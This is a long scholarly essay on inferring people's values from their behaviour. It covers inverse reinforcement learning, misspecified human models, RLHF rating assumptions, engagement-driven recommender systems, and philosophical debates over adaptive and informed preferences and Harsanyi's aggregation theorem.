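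Their argument is that any planner and reward function that fit Ana's behaviour also provide a program for that behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces what she does. So no explanation can be much simpler than the shortest program for her behaviour. The reflex explanation takes that program and adds a few lines that set every score to zero and make the planner ignore the scores. A fully general version of the first explanation gives a score of 1 to whatever Ana does in each situation and zero to everything else, and has her take the highest score. The third gives a score of -1 to whatever she does and zero to everything else, and has her take the lowest. Each adds only a few lines to the program for her behaviour, so all three are close to the simplest explanation possible.

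Favouring simpler explanations also fails to separate a sensible explanation from its mirror image. If we reverse every score and have the planner treat each score as its opposite, the behaviour stays the same. In the mirror image of the dieting explanation, Ana would rather have the cake, tries to get the outcome she likes least, and keeps failing because cake is within reach. This account is absurd, but it takes only a few more lines to write down.

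Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the result depends on how one measures simplicity. A program's length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. They restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, which can briefly express operations such as reversing a sign, but nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also consider measures that count a program's running time as well as its length. The reflex explanation still does well on these, but the other two do so only if the planner can read the program that calculates the scores and not just the scores. Penalising only complicated reward functions favours the reflex explanation, and penalising only complicated planners favours the other two. Requiring equal complexity from the planner and the reward function would exclude all three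 but would allow mixtures, such as an Ana who acts by reflex in half of all situations and rationally in the rest.

The weakest step is the claim that a sensible explanation is more complicated than these, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture. They point out that a sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in every situation, and that people disagree about which choices are errors. This suggests that a sensible explanation would be long, but doesn't show that it would be longer than the shortest program for Ana's behaviour. If her brain contains aims and some faulty ways of pursuing them, that program may well describe them, and the reflex explanation would then be the sensible one with a few lines added. Those lines could matter, because under the usual formula each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, so ten extra bits reduce it about a thousandfold.

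This reply works well against the reflex explanation but less well against the mirror image. Engineers often write programs that minimise a penalty instead of maximising a reward. In a language built for this, the shortest description of Ana might be a planner that picks the option with the lowest number and a table that gives cake the lowest number. Nothing in the program determines whether the numbers measure what she likes or what she dislikes. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore give strong reasons to think that simplicity alone can't identify what a person wants, but they don't show that it favours the absurd explanations over the sensible one.

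People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share further assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody can derive them from observation alone.

### Naming the biases or learning them

One approach is to specify the possible biases in advance. In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built a program that inferred people's preferences together with their present bias and false beliefs. In one example, a walker sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another walker takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A model with a present-bias parameter can explain both walkers as preferring the café when they plan ahead, with only the second foreseeing the temptation.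 In Ana's case, such a model would favour the dieting explanation, because she orders fruit the day before.

The approach assumes that the list of biases includes the ones that matter. It also assumes that Ana's plans reflect her aims and that her choices on the spot are the errors, the judgement Bernheim and Rangel said choices could not justify.

Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from behaviour instead of listing them in advance. An observer who already knows what people want in some tasks can learn a model of how they plan, including their mistakes, and then use that model unchanged to infer what they want in other tasks. In a second version, where no goals were known, the program started with a model of a nearly rational planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour. Skalse and Abate report that the group met significant practical challenges.

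The first version assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both sets of tasks. That is doubtful, because consistency in the laboratory was a poor predictor of consistency in the supermarket among the shoppers Chen and colleagues studied. The approach is most promising where the known tasks closely resemble the unknown ones. The second version assumes that people are close to rational. This rules out an Ana who always chooses the worst option, but it may also lead the program to treat a strong bias as a preference.

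### Assuming limited but sensible thinking

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that any list of biases will leave some out. They suggest assuming instead that people are resource-rational, meaning that their errors come from saving time and effort. They think this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it is a stronger assumption than simplicity.

It counts heavily against the third explanation. Finding the worst option takes as much thought as finding the best, so an Ana who hates cake gains nothing by seeking it out. It counts less against the reflex explanation, because a reflex that takes no thought is the best method for someone who doesn't care about dessert. The observer would need to see Ana go to some trouble for the cake, say by walking ten minutes to another canteen. Armstrong and Mindermann add that many habits that are wasteful now may have been efficient in the environments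 where they evolved. But an observer could use this fact only by assuming that people's goals match evolution's, which they clearly don't.

Narrower assumptions about limited thinking can improve predictions. Kim and colleagues used records of 52 people steering a simulated pedestrian across a road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. They assumed that each person looked only a limited number of steps ahead, that this number could change with the situation, and that the reward function stayed the same. In rounds held back for testing, their model's top prediction matched people's actions 65% of the time in the pedestrian task and 72% in the driving task, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method without these limits.

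Better predictions alone do not show that the inferred rewards are more accurate, since all four explanations of Ana's cake predict her behaviour perfectly. Here the rewards were consistent with those the standard method found, so most of the improvement presumably came from the planner. People's estimated foresight was correlated with their own reports of anxiety and impulsiveness, which were not used to fit the model. This is somewhat better evidence that the model had captured something real.

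### People who are imperfect, learning or biased

Other recent work requires less than a full model of the planner. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only that the observer knows, for each of several people, an upper limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best. The observer then rules out every reward function under which any of these people would have done worse than their limit. Adding people can only shrink the set of reward functions that remain. Under some conditions, the only ones left are those that make the behaviour that is actually best optimal, even if nobody in the data comes close to behaving that way.

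But a reward function that gives everything the same score always satisfies the limits, because under it nobody can fall short of the best. This is the reflex explanation again, and the researchers have to add further conditions to rule it out. The limits are also hard to justify from behaviour, since an observer who knew how far Ana fell short of the best would already know a good deal about what is best for her.

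People may also choose badly because they are still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone trying different kinds of film. If an observer assumes only that the viewer's average shortfall eventually disappears, the observer can do well at predicting the best option by guessing that it is whatever the viewer chose last. But the observer can't reliably learn how much better that option is than the others, because a viewer who settles on thrillers soon stops providing information about comedies. If the observer instead assumes that the viewer follows the softmax rule and that the viewer's estimates approach the truth, the observer can recover the whole reward function up to a constant. This is possible because the viewer still chooses comedies occasionally, and the observer can infer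 from how often this happens how much the viewer likes them. Both results depend on the viewer eventually learning correctly.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Suppose Ana tries two cafés where 80% and 60% of meals are good, but she fails to notice half of the good ones. She will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose two cafés serve good meals 40% and 30% of the time. The paper proves that if both people start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, an observer who sees only which café each person chooses can do no better than guess which of them is biased, no matter how many choices the observer sees.

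The observer may do better if she can intervene. Suppose Ana instead has confirmation bias, and dismisses a bad meal as a fluke when she already expects the café to be good. If the observer arranges a long run of bad meals at Ana's favourite café, an unbiased person will stop going, while Ana will carry on. Biechy and colleagues prove that if Ana starts out confident enough, a finite run can make the chance of misclassifying her as small as the observer likes. But the test fails if Ana's bias is to overlook good meals, since she then notices every bad one just as an unbiased person would. The observer therefore has to know what kind of bias she is looking for. Whether she could detect confirmation bias just by watching is an open question.

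### Looking inside, and asking

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, so some evidence might come from how they reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably has a weaker hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could inspect the code to see whether it calls when its estimated chance of winning is high or low.

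Gul and Pesendorfer wanted to keep this kind of evidence out of economics, but here it would distinguish two opposite aims when a single choice can't. The observer still has to assume that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. The brain's variables have no labels, so a neuroscientist would have to work out what they represent, partly from behaviour.

The easiest way to find out what Ana wants is to ask her. She may say that she is on a diet and wishes she hadn't taken the cake. But her answer is also behaviour, and any of the four explanations can fit it by adding that she is lying or doesn't know what she wants. To treat her words as evidence, the observer must assume that people usually mean what they say and have some insight into what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of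 the questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give most weight to what people would choose if they were more thoughtful and better informed. This also assumes that reflection brings people closer to their values and doesn't just change them.

These assumptions are still easier to defend than most of the others, because people rely on them whenever they talk, and an observer can compare what Ana says with what she does. Suppose she says she is dieting, orders fruit a day ahead, and stops taking cake once the canteen moves it out of sight. If she is sincere, her diet explains all of this. An observer who thinks she simply wants cake has to assume that what she says is false, that her orders reflect a passing taste for fruit, and that she stopped taking cake when it was moved by coincidence.

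## What a wrong model of people costs a system that learns from them

Every method of learning from behaviour makes assumptions about how people choose, and some of those assumptions will be wrong. If a friend wrongly concludes that Ana wants cake, the result is an unwanted slice. A company that makes the same kind of mistake when it ranks posts or trains a chatbot repeats it for millions of people. Still, a crude model of people works well for some tasks.

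### Routes on a map

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. As of 2026, Rawat and Rust knew of no larger published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning.

Barnes and colleagues counted a recommended route as correct only if it exactly matched the traveller's. Worldwide, the fastest route matched 38.9% of car trips. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%. The learned rewards raised it to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16% over the hand-tuned penalties. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they could test only in some regions, the gain was 24%.

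The choice of planner made little difference. In tests that used a simple reward function on nine metropolitan areas, a planner that always takes the best route matched 42.4% of car trips, while three noisy planners matched between 45.2% and 45.5%. Giving the best of the three a much more detailed reward function raised its match rate to 50.3%.

Route finding suits the method unusually well. The traveller has entered a destination, so the program doesn't have to infer her goal. Each turn leads to one known road, and a half-hour drive is short enough that the model doesn't need to discount its later stages. The program is also scored on how well it predicts what people do, so it doesn't have to separate their preferences from their habits and mistakes. If drivers avoid a good road because they have never noticed it, a program that avoids it too will score well.

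A learned reward can produce good recommendations without reflecting what people like, as happened with one road in Nottingham. The map wrongly marked the road as private because it has a gate, which is never closed. Drivers used it anyway, so the program learned a large reward for the gated stretch, which cancelled out the error. The program recommends the road correctly, but not because drivers like passing the gate. The trips also came from people who were using navigation, and many of them were presumably following the app's suggestions. Their behaviour, like staying in a default pension, is then weaker evidence of what they would have chosen for themselves.

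### When a biased person looks merely noisy

Outside route finding, researchers often want to learn the reward itself, but they can't check their answer against what a real person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore used simulated people whose rewards and biases they had chosen. Some overestimated their control over chance, some were too optimistic, and some looked only a few steps ahead. A program then estimated their rewards from their behavior.

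When the program treated biased people as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Ana's lunches show how this can happen. Suppose again that the canteen puts the soup first, so she takes it eight days in ten although she prefers curry by one unit. An observer initially thinks she is equally likely to prefer either dish by one unit, and assumes softmax noise with β = 1. Each soup she takes multiplies the odds that she prefers soup by e, and each curry divides them by e. After ten lunches, the odds are e⁶ to 1, about 400 to 1, in favour of soup. The probability the observer gives to her true preference, curry, has fallen from 50% to about 0.25%.

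If the observer knew how strongly position affects Ana, the same ten lunches would be evidence that she prefers curry, by about 8 to 1. Someone who preferred soup by one unit and also had it put in front of her would take it 97% of the time, so two curries in ten lunches would be surprising.

A bias can make a person's values easier to infer than perfect rationality would, provided the observer models the bias correctly. In one of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a driver has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between two cars however much she cares about speed, so her choice doesn't reveal how much she cares. A short-sighted driver does the same if speed matters little to her, but if it matters a lot, she goes off the road to overtake the car in front. The program inferring drivers' values considered four candidate rewards. It typically gave the true one a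 50% chance when drivers planned three steps ahead, 44% at five steps, and 25% at seven, which is no better than guessing.

Random errors can help in the same way. If Ana never made a mistake, she would take the curry every day whether she preferred it slightly or strongly. If she takes it 73% of the time, an observer who knows β can work out how strongly she prefers it.

These results are a good reason to study people's biases instead of just treating them as random noise, but they come from simulations in which the right model was available. Chan and colleagues found that a rough model often helps too, with a program given the type of bias but not its strength doing better in many cases than one that assumed random noise. But the program needed a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

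### Whether small errors stay small

No model of people will ever be exact, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it may not. When actions can vary continuously, as in steering, they could construct, for any set of observed actions, a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived, because this person departs from the model only at the actions the observer happened to record.

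For better-behaved cases, they proved a reassuring result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions)

The error is the distance between the true and inferred reward parameters. The divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error. The result requires, roughly, that an action which becomes less likely as some reward rises never becomes more likely again as that reward rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this condition fails, although it sounds natural, since making chocolate better should never lead a chocolate lover to choose vanilla.

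They also tested the idea on ten people playing a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that modelled them as experts could infer the wrong location for the pad. As the researchers made the program's model less like an expert and more like the real players, its error shrank. They found no sign that a small mistake in the model could cause a very large one in the inferred reward.

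Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard. They asked which errors in the model would still let an observer with unlimited data infer a reward whose best behaviour is exactly the same as the true reward's.

- A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no errors at all.
- A softmax model tolerates any error as long as, in every situation, the best actions are the ones the person takes most often.
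- If the reward must also rank all the worse ways of behaving correctly, the softmax model tolerates only a wrong value of β.

The softmax model is therefore much safer than assuming that people choose perfectly. But it tolerates error only within limits, and those limits matter for real people. For example, if Ana prefers curry but takes the soup eight days in ten, she breaks the condition in the second item.

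None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Ana's evening class, for example, is worth 9 to her in total, against 8 for an evening at home. Her real discount factor is 0.9 a day. If the observer assumes 0.5, one explanation that fits her behaviour is that enjoying the class is worth 12 to her and being tired the next day is worth −6, since 12 − 0.5 × 6 = 9. Somebody who then uses those rewards with the correct factor will value attending at only 12 − 0.9 × 6 = 6.6 and advise her to stay at home. This is a practical problem because discount factors are hard to observe and researchers often choose them somewhat arbitrarily.

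Hong and colleagues, by contrast, proved a limit on the damage from a wrong discount factor. The two results are compatible. Skalse and Abate count even a slight change in the best behaviour as a failure, and they expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct recommendations. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data, which rules out the ambiguity that caused the trouble in Ana's case. Their limit is also very loose, so the experiments are better grounds for optimism. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.89 mistaken for 0.90, the limit allows a divergence of 3.6, although the divergence between always taking the curry and tossing a coin is only 0.69.

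Mistakes about a person's situation can do as much damage as mistakes about her reasoning. Skalse and Abate proved that the models aren't robust to wrong assumptions about what each action leads to, either. Freedman and colleagues (2020), cited in Skalse and Abate's later paper, found that wrong assumptions about which options a person had can be catastrophic. Hausman's objection about the man who wrongly thinks a pizzeria is closed applies to these programs too.

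### One score for every answer

Developers who use RLHF make a similar simplification when they train language models. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) traces the method to the Bradley–Terry formula, the softmax rule for two options with scores in place of utilities.

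The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from how it behaved before. In theory the best result is

P(answer) proportional to (its earlier probability) × exp(r/τ)

where a larger τ means a heavier penalty. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model but keep the Bradley–Terry formula.

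The formula assumes that each answer has one score, whoever is judging it and whatever they compare it with. Cycles break this assumption. Suppose raters prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time, perhaps because a different quality stands out in each comparison. If the developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores are all the same, and the formula wrongly predicts that raters are indifferent. If she collects more comparisons of A and B than of the other pairs, A gets the highest score only because she sampled the pairs unequally.

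Raters with different preferences cause a different problem. If 60% of raters always prefer a blunt answer and 40% always prefer a gentle one, the blunt answer's score is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if every rater slightly preferred bluntness and chose it 60% of the time. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise comparisons can't reveal the mix of types among raters, and that researchers need rankings of three or more answers to identify it.

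Training can then make the language model almost always give the answer that a modest majority prefers. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, it gives the blunt one 60% of the time at τ = 1, but 98% of the time at τ = 0.1. With no penalty, it always gives the blunt answer, and the 40% who prefer the other answer never get it. A developer could let users choose on a single matter of taste, but the problem is harder to notice when the score combines thousands of such disagreements.

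### Raters who contradict themselves

The formula also assumes that raters have preferences to report. People often answer survey questions without having an opinion, and Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behavior in two public collections of ratings used in alignment research. One rater scored the same exchange, in which a chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rater scored two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0 for harm, although the requests meant the same thing.

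These are extreme cases, but milder ones were common. When the same person rated two differently worded requests with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in which someone rated the same exchange twice and gave scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 57% of these cases and had formed one on the spot in 32%.

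The less consistent raters also judged requests to be less harmful, by 13 points on average. Dropping the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Collecting more ratings would average out random contradictions, but adding more raters of the same kind would not remove this difference.

Consistent raters aren't necessarily right. Someone who scores every request 100 is perfectly consistent, and anyone who scores near the top of the scale has less room to contradict herself, which may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters for consistency produces better reward models. They also accept that many comparisons, such as those between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, probably reflect stable preferences. The 18.6% is best read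 as measuring how much the verdict depends on which raters the developer counts.

Alignment researchers seldom discuss what the ratings measure. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 87% relied on maximising utility in some form.

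The sample probably overstates the first and last figures for the field as a whole. Smart and colleagues drew it from work that cited four influential papers, all closely tied to learning from human feedback, and they note that this kind of training involves maximising utility by design. The people who read the papers for the study also disagreed fairly often about whether a paper had defined values. Using preferences as evidence of values can also be reasonable, since a rater who prefers the more honest answer may well do so because she values honesty. The 79% figure is more worrying, because researchers who haven't said what they mean by values can't check whether the ratings capture them.

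### Clicking without approving

Recommender systems predict what each user will click, watch or reply to and show more of it, usually without asking for ratings. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a system to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. If it had held salad, she would probably have welcomed the refill.

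In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. After each post, there is a probability p that the post has hooked the impulsive self, which moves on to the next one without deciding anything. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. After each post, there is also a probability q that she still wants more. While she does, a post is worth v to her on average, and once she has had enough, further posts are worth nothing. Every post also costs her W, the value of what she could have been doing instead. It follows that, if she opens the app,

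average posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the posts she wanted to see, and the second covers those she sees only because she can't stop. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Posts viewed | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More worthwhile | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
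| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More compulsive still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

A company that measures only how many posts people view would count all three changes as improvements. In the last row, though, the thoughtful self foresees that a visit will leave her worse off, so she stops opening the app. Engagement rises steadily and then collapses, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts. The company in their model cares only about its users' welfare, but it goes wrong because it assumes that people choose what they want.

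In the model, the thoughtful self's preferences count as the real ones. Bernheim and Rangel would object that choices alone can't justify this. A company that wants to use the model therefore needs other evidence, and the obvious source is what users say.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They gathered the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users saw both sets mixed together and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

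The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). They also made users feel worse about that side. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, yet the users in this study did not prefer the political tweets it picked. The algorithm's tweets made users feel happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

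Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the tweets each user had said they most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more content that agreed with the user's existing views. Some users may also have given answers they thought made them look good.

That study compared timelines without changing what people saw in everyday use. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned recommendations to 6,488 people in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. Some recommendations matched what people actually preferred, and others matched what they ideally wanted to prefer. Those based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people who received them felt better off and more often thought their time had been well spent. These last two outcomes are self-reports, so they can't show whether people would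 still be glad of the change months later.

A company can learn from behaviour without trusting every click or surveying everyone about everything. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest combining behaviour with small amounts of other data to learn which content is more like chips and which is more like salad. If a redesign lengthens visits and a sample of users also say their time was better spent, the company has some reason to keep it. If visits lengthen while those ratings fall, the redesign has probably given users more of the content that is like chips.

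## Which preferences should count in ethics

A company that redesigns its app around what users ideally want is treating some of their preferences as more important than others. It needs a reason for doing so, and recording more clicks won't provide one.

Suppose an observer knew Ana's complete preference ranking, including that she prefers giving $20 a month to the shelter to keeping it. He still wouldn't know whether giving is good for her, for the reasons Sen gave. He also wouldn't know whether giving is right, because that depends partly on the people at the shelter, and her ranking doesn't show how much their interests matter.

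Either conclusion requires a further principle, such as "people are better off when they get what they prefer". Someone who rejects that principle can accept every fact about Ana's choices, so more facts about her choices won't settle the disagreement.

### Taking preferences as they are

The simplest principle counts everyone's actual preferences equally. Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, calls this subjective welfarism. She rejects it but thinks its motive, respect for people and their choices, is a good one. Anyone who overrules someone's preferences has to claim to know better than that person how their life should go, and people who make such claims are often mistaken or self-serving. The economist John Harsanyi held that a person's own wants must be the ultimate test of what is good for him. Nussbaum suggests that Harsanyi could make sense of the claim that something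 a person wants is bad for him only if, at some deeper level, the person wants something else.

Few people who base ethics on preferences accept every preference. The economist Christopher Bliss defends a strong version of this view, but he lets experts correct people in poor countries who don't realise how unhealthy they are. Malice is a harder problem. If thousands of people would each slightly enjoy seeing one man humiliated, adding up their preferences could favour humiliating him. Harsanyi therefore excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice, arguing that concern for other people's preferences rests on goodwill, so the hostile part of someone's personality should not count. Nussbaum replies that this is a moral judgement brought in from outside the preferences. She seems to be right, since a malicious person may be well informed and perfectly consistent.

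People may also want little because little is available to them. In *Sour grapes*, an essay first published in 1982, Jon Elster asked why satisfying wants should be the test of justice if people adjust their wants to what is possible. The fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A utilitarian would say he loses nothing if somebody keeps him away from the grapes, even though he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them.

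Nussbaum gives examples from India. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage, apparently thinking of abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma didn't protest when the brick kiln where she worked paid women less for heavier work and denied them promotion. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor, none of which a government relying on their earlier contentment would have provided.

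Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, replies that this argument confuses preferring something, which means being disposed to choose it, with longing for it. Jayamma had good reason to think that she couldn't get a better job, so she didn't waste energy wishing for one, but she would gladly have accepted one. Similarly, a woman may stay with a violent husband because she would otherwise be homeless. She prefers abuse to homelessness, but she would prefer a safe home to both, and a government that cares about her preferences should try to provide one.

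This warning is useful to anyone who infers values from choices, because a choice among a few options shows only how the person ranks those options. But Baber defines a preference as what someone would choose after due deliberation, given all the relevant information, so she is defending corrected preferences rather than actual ones. Her reply also fails for a woman who would turn down the better job because she has learned to think she doesn't deserve it. Baber accepts that such cases exist but argues that they are rarer than critics suppose. She also objects that Nussbaum inferred Jayamma's views on her rights without discussing them with her. To find out how common the problem is, researchers would have to ask such women and offer them better options.

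### What people would want if they knew more

Harsanyi thought ethics should count a person's "true" preferences, the ones he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a similar test, based on whether a desire would survive repeated and vivid reflection on the facts. One of his examples is a rich man who grew up poor and still can't bear to buy luxuries. Brandt thought the man could overcome the aversion by firmly reminding himself that his situation had changed.

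These views are attractive because they allow for mistakes without appealing to anyone else's idea of a good life. In Peter Railton's 1986 example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids, so those are good for him even though he craves milk.

Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie would want his actual, ignorant self to want. Asking what the informed Lonnie would want for himself could give a useless answer, because someone who knows everything doesn't need a doctor's advice or an evening class.

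But it is unclear why a fully informed version of a person should be a good judge of what is good for the actual person. David Sobel argued in 1994 that someone with vastly greater knowledge might see our lives as we would see life after severe brain damage, and might not think them worth living. He also doubted that one person could take in all the relevant facts. Comparing two ways of life properly may require knowing what each is like from the inside, and someone who already knows the alternatives can't experience life in an Amish community as a person who has never known anything else does. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that people's personalities affect how they respond to information. If learning all the facts would turn Ana into someone with a different character, it is hard to see why that person's wishes should settle what is good for Ana.

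Learning the facts may also fail to change what people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if Brandt's rich man avoids luxuries because he thinks he can't afford them, reflection corrects a belief, not a basic preference. If the aversion has become part of his character, he may still have it when he knows exactly how rich he is, and he is not obviously irrational.

The condition about the right state of mind is also hard to apply without some view of what is good for people. Nussbaum describes videos, made by an Indian organisation of self-employed women, that show poor women doing unfamiliar things, such as working in health care. Viewers gain confidence and want more for themselves. Most people would say that the videos improved their preferences, but nobody would say so of videos that taught women to stay indoors or put up with violence, although those can change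 preferences too. Telling the two apart requires a view of what is good for women. Edelman and colleagues make the same objection to proposals for correcting the preferences that AI systems learn, asking what counts as "full information".

These objections apply much less to small corrections than to large ones. We can tell Lonnie that he is dehydrated and see whether he still wants the milk, so he remains the judge. But nobody can consult a Lonnie who knows everything, so whoever speaks for him is likely to rely on their own values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that information doesn't help when a person's values themselves change, as they may when someone devotes herself to an art. Her later preferences differ from her earlier ones without being better informed.

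### Adding people together

Even if everyone's preferences were beyond criticism, they would conflict. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, offered a way to combine them that seems to assume very little. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the conditions of his theorem for a fixed group of people:

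1. Each individual's ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory.
2. Society's ranking of the same gambles also obeys it.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, society ranks it at least as high. If it is also strictly better for someone, society ranks it strictly higher.

It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

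with every weight positive.

The argument takes three steps. First, if two gambles give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so society must be indifferent too. Society's valuation of a gamble therefore depends only on each person's expected utility. Next, suppose we toss a fair coin to choose between outcomes x and y. Each person's expected utility is halfway between her utilities for x and y. Society also obeys expected utility theory, so its value for the toss is halfway between its values for x and y. The same holds at any other odds, and only weighted sums, possibly with an added constant that doesn't affect the ranking, always have this property. Finally, the weights must be positive because helping one person without hurting anyone else counts as an improvement.

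The theorem rules out, for example, a society that multiplies two people's utilities together because it dislikes inequality. Suppose this society can either give both people a utility of 4 or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. The product is 16 for the equal division and 0 however the coin lands, so the society chooses the equal division. But each person expects 5 from the toss and would prefer it, so the society has overruled a unanimous preference.

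The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we multiply all of Ana's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, society's ranking stays the same. To justify equal weights, Harsanyi imagined someone choosing between societies with an equal chance of being anyone in them. Such a person would maximise the average of everyone's utilities. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* notes that he thought this needed no additional ethical assumption. John Rawls argued that the person would instead pick the society whose worst-off members do best. Equal weights also require a common unit for different people's utilities, which choices don't provide. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts that the theorem supports only a weighted sum.

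Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the utilities in the theorem may not measure welfare. Suppose welfare has its own scale, and two people are both cautious enough that their utilities are the square roots of their welfare. Each would then accept a guaranteed welfare of 25 in place of an even chance of 0 or 100.

| Option | Welfare of each | Total welfare | Utility of each | Total utility |
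|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 and 0 | 10 |
| Equal | 36 and 36 | 72 | 6 and 6 | 12 |

A utilitarian who adds up welfare chooses the unequal option, but Harsanyi's formula with equal weights ranks the equal one higher. His theorem would then be correct as mathematics but wouldn't support utilitarianism as most people understand it.

Greaves replies that the first column of figures rests on too strong an assumption. People can say which of two outcomes is better for someone, but before decision theory nothing settled whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. Harsanyi gave "welfare" a precise scale, and in her view the remaining dispute is about what the word means. This is a good answer to critics who can't say what else would set the scale, but it is weaker against Sen, who thought people could judge the size of improvements by introspection. People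 do seem able to judge that recovering from a migraine is a bigger improvement than getting a slightly better lunch, though not exactly how much bigger.

The conditions are also more demanding than they look. Echenique and colleagues found that hardly anyone's choices fit expected utility theory exactly, so we can't apply the theorem directly to people's actual preferences. Greaves avoids this problem by reading the individual rankings as rankings of what is better for each person, whatever that person prefers, but then we can't get the rankings from choices alone. Unanimity can also be misleading when people have different beliefs. For example, two duellists may both want to fight because each is sure he will win.

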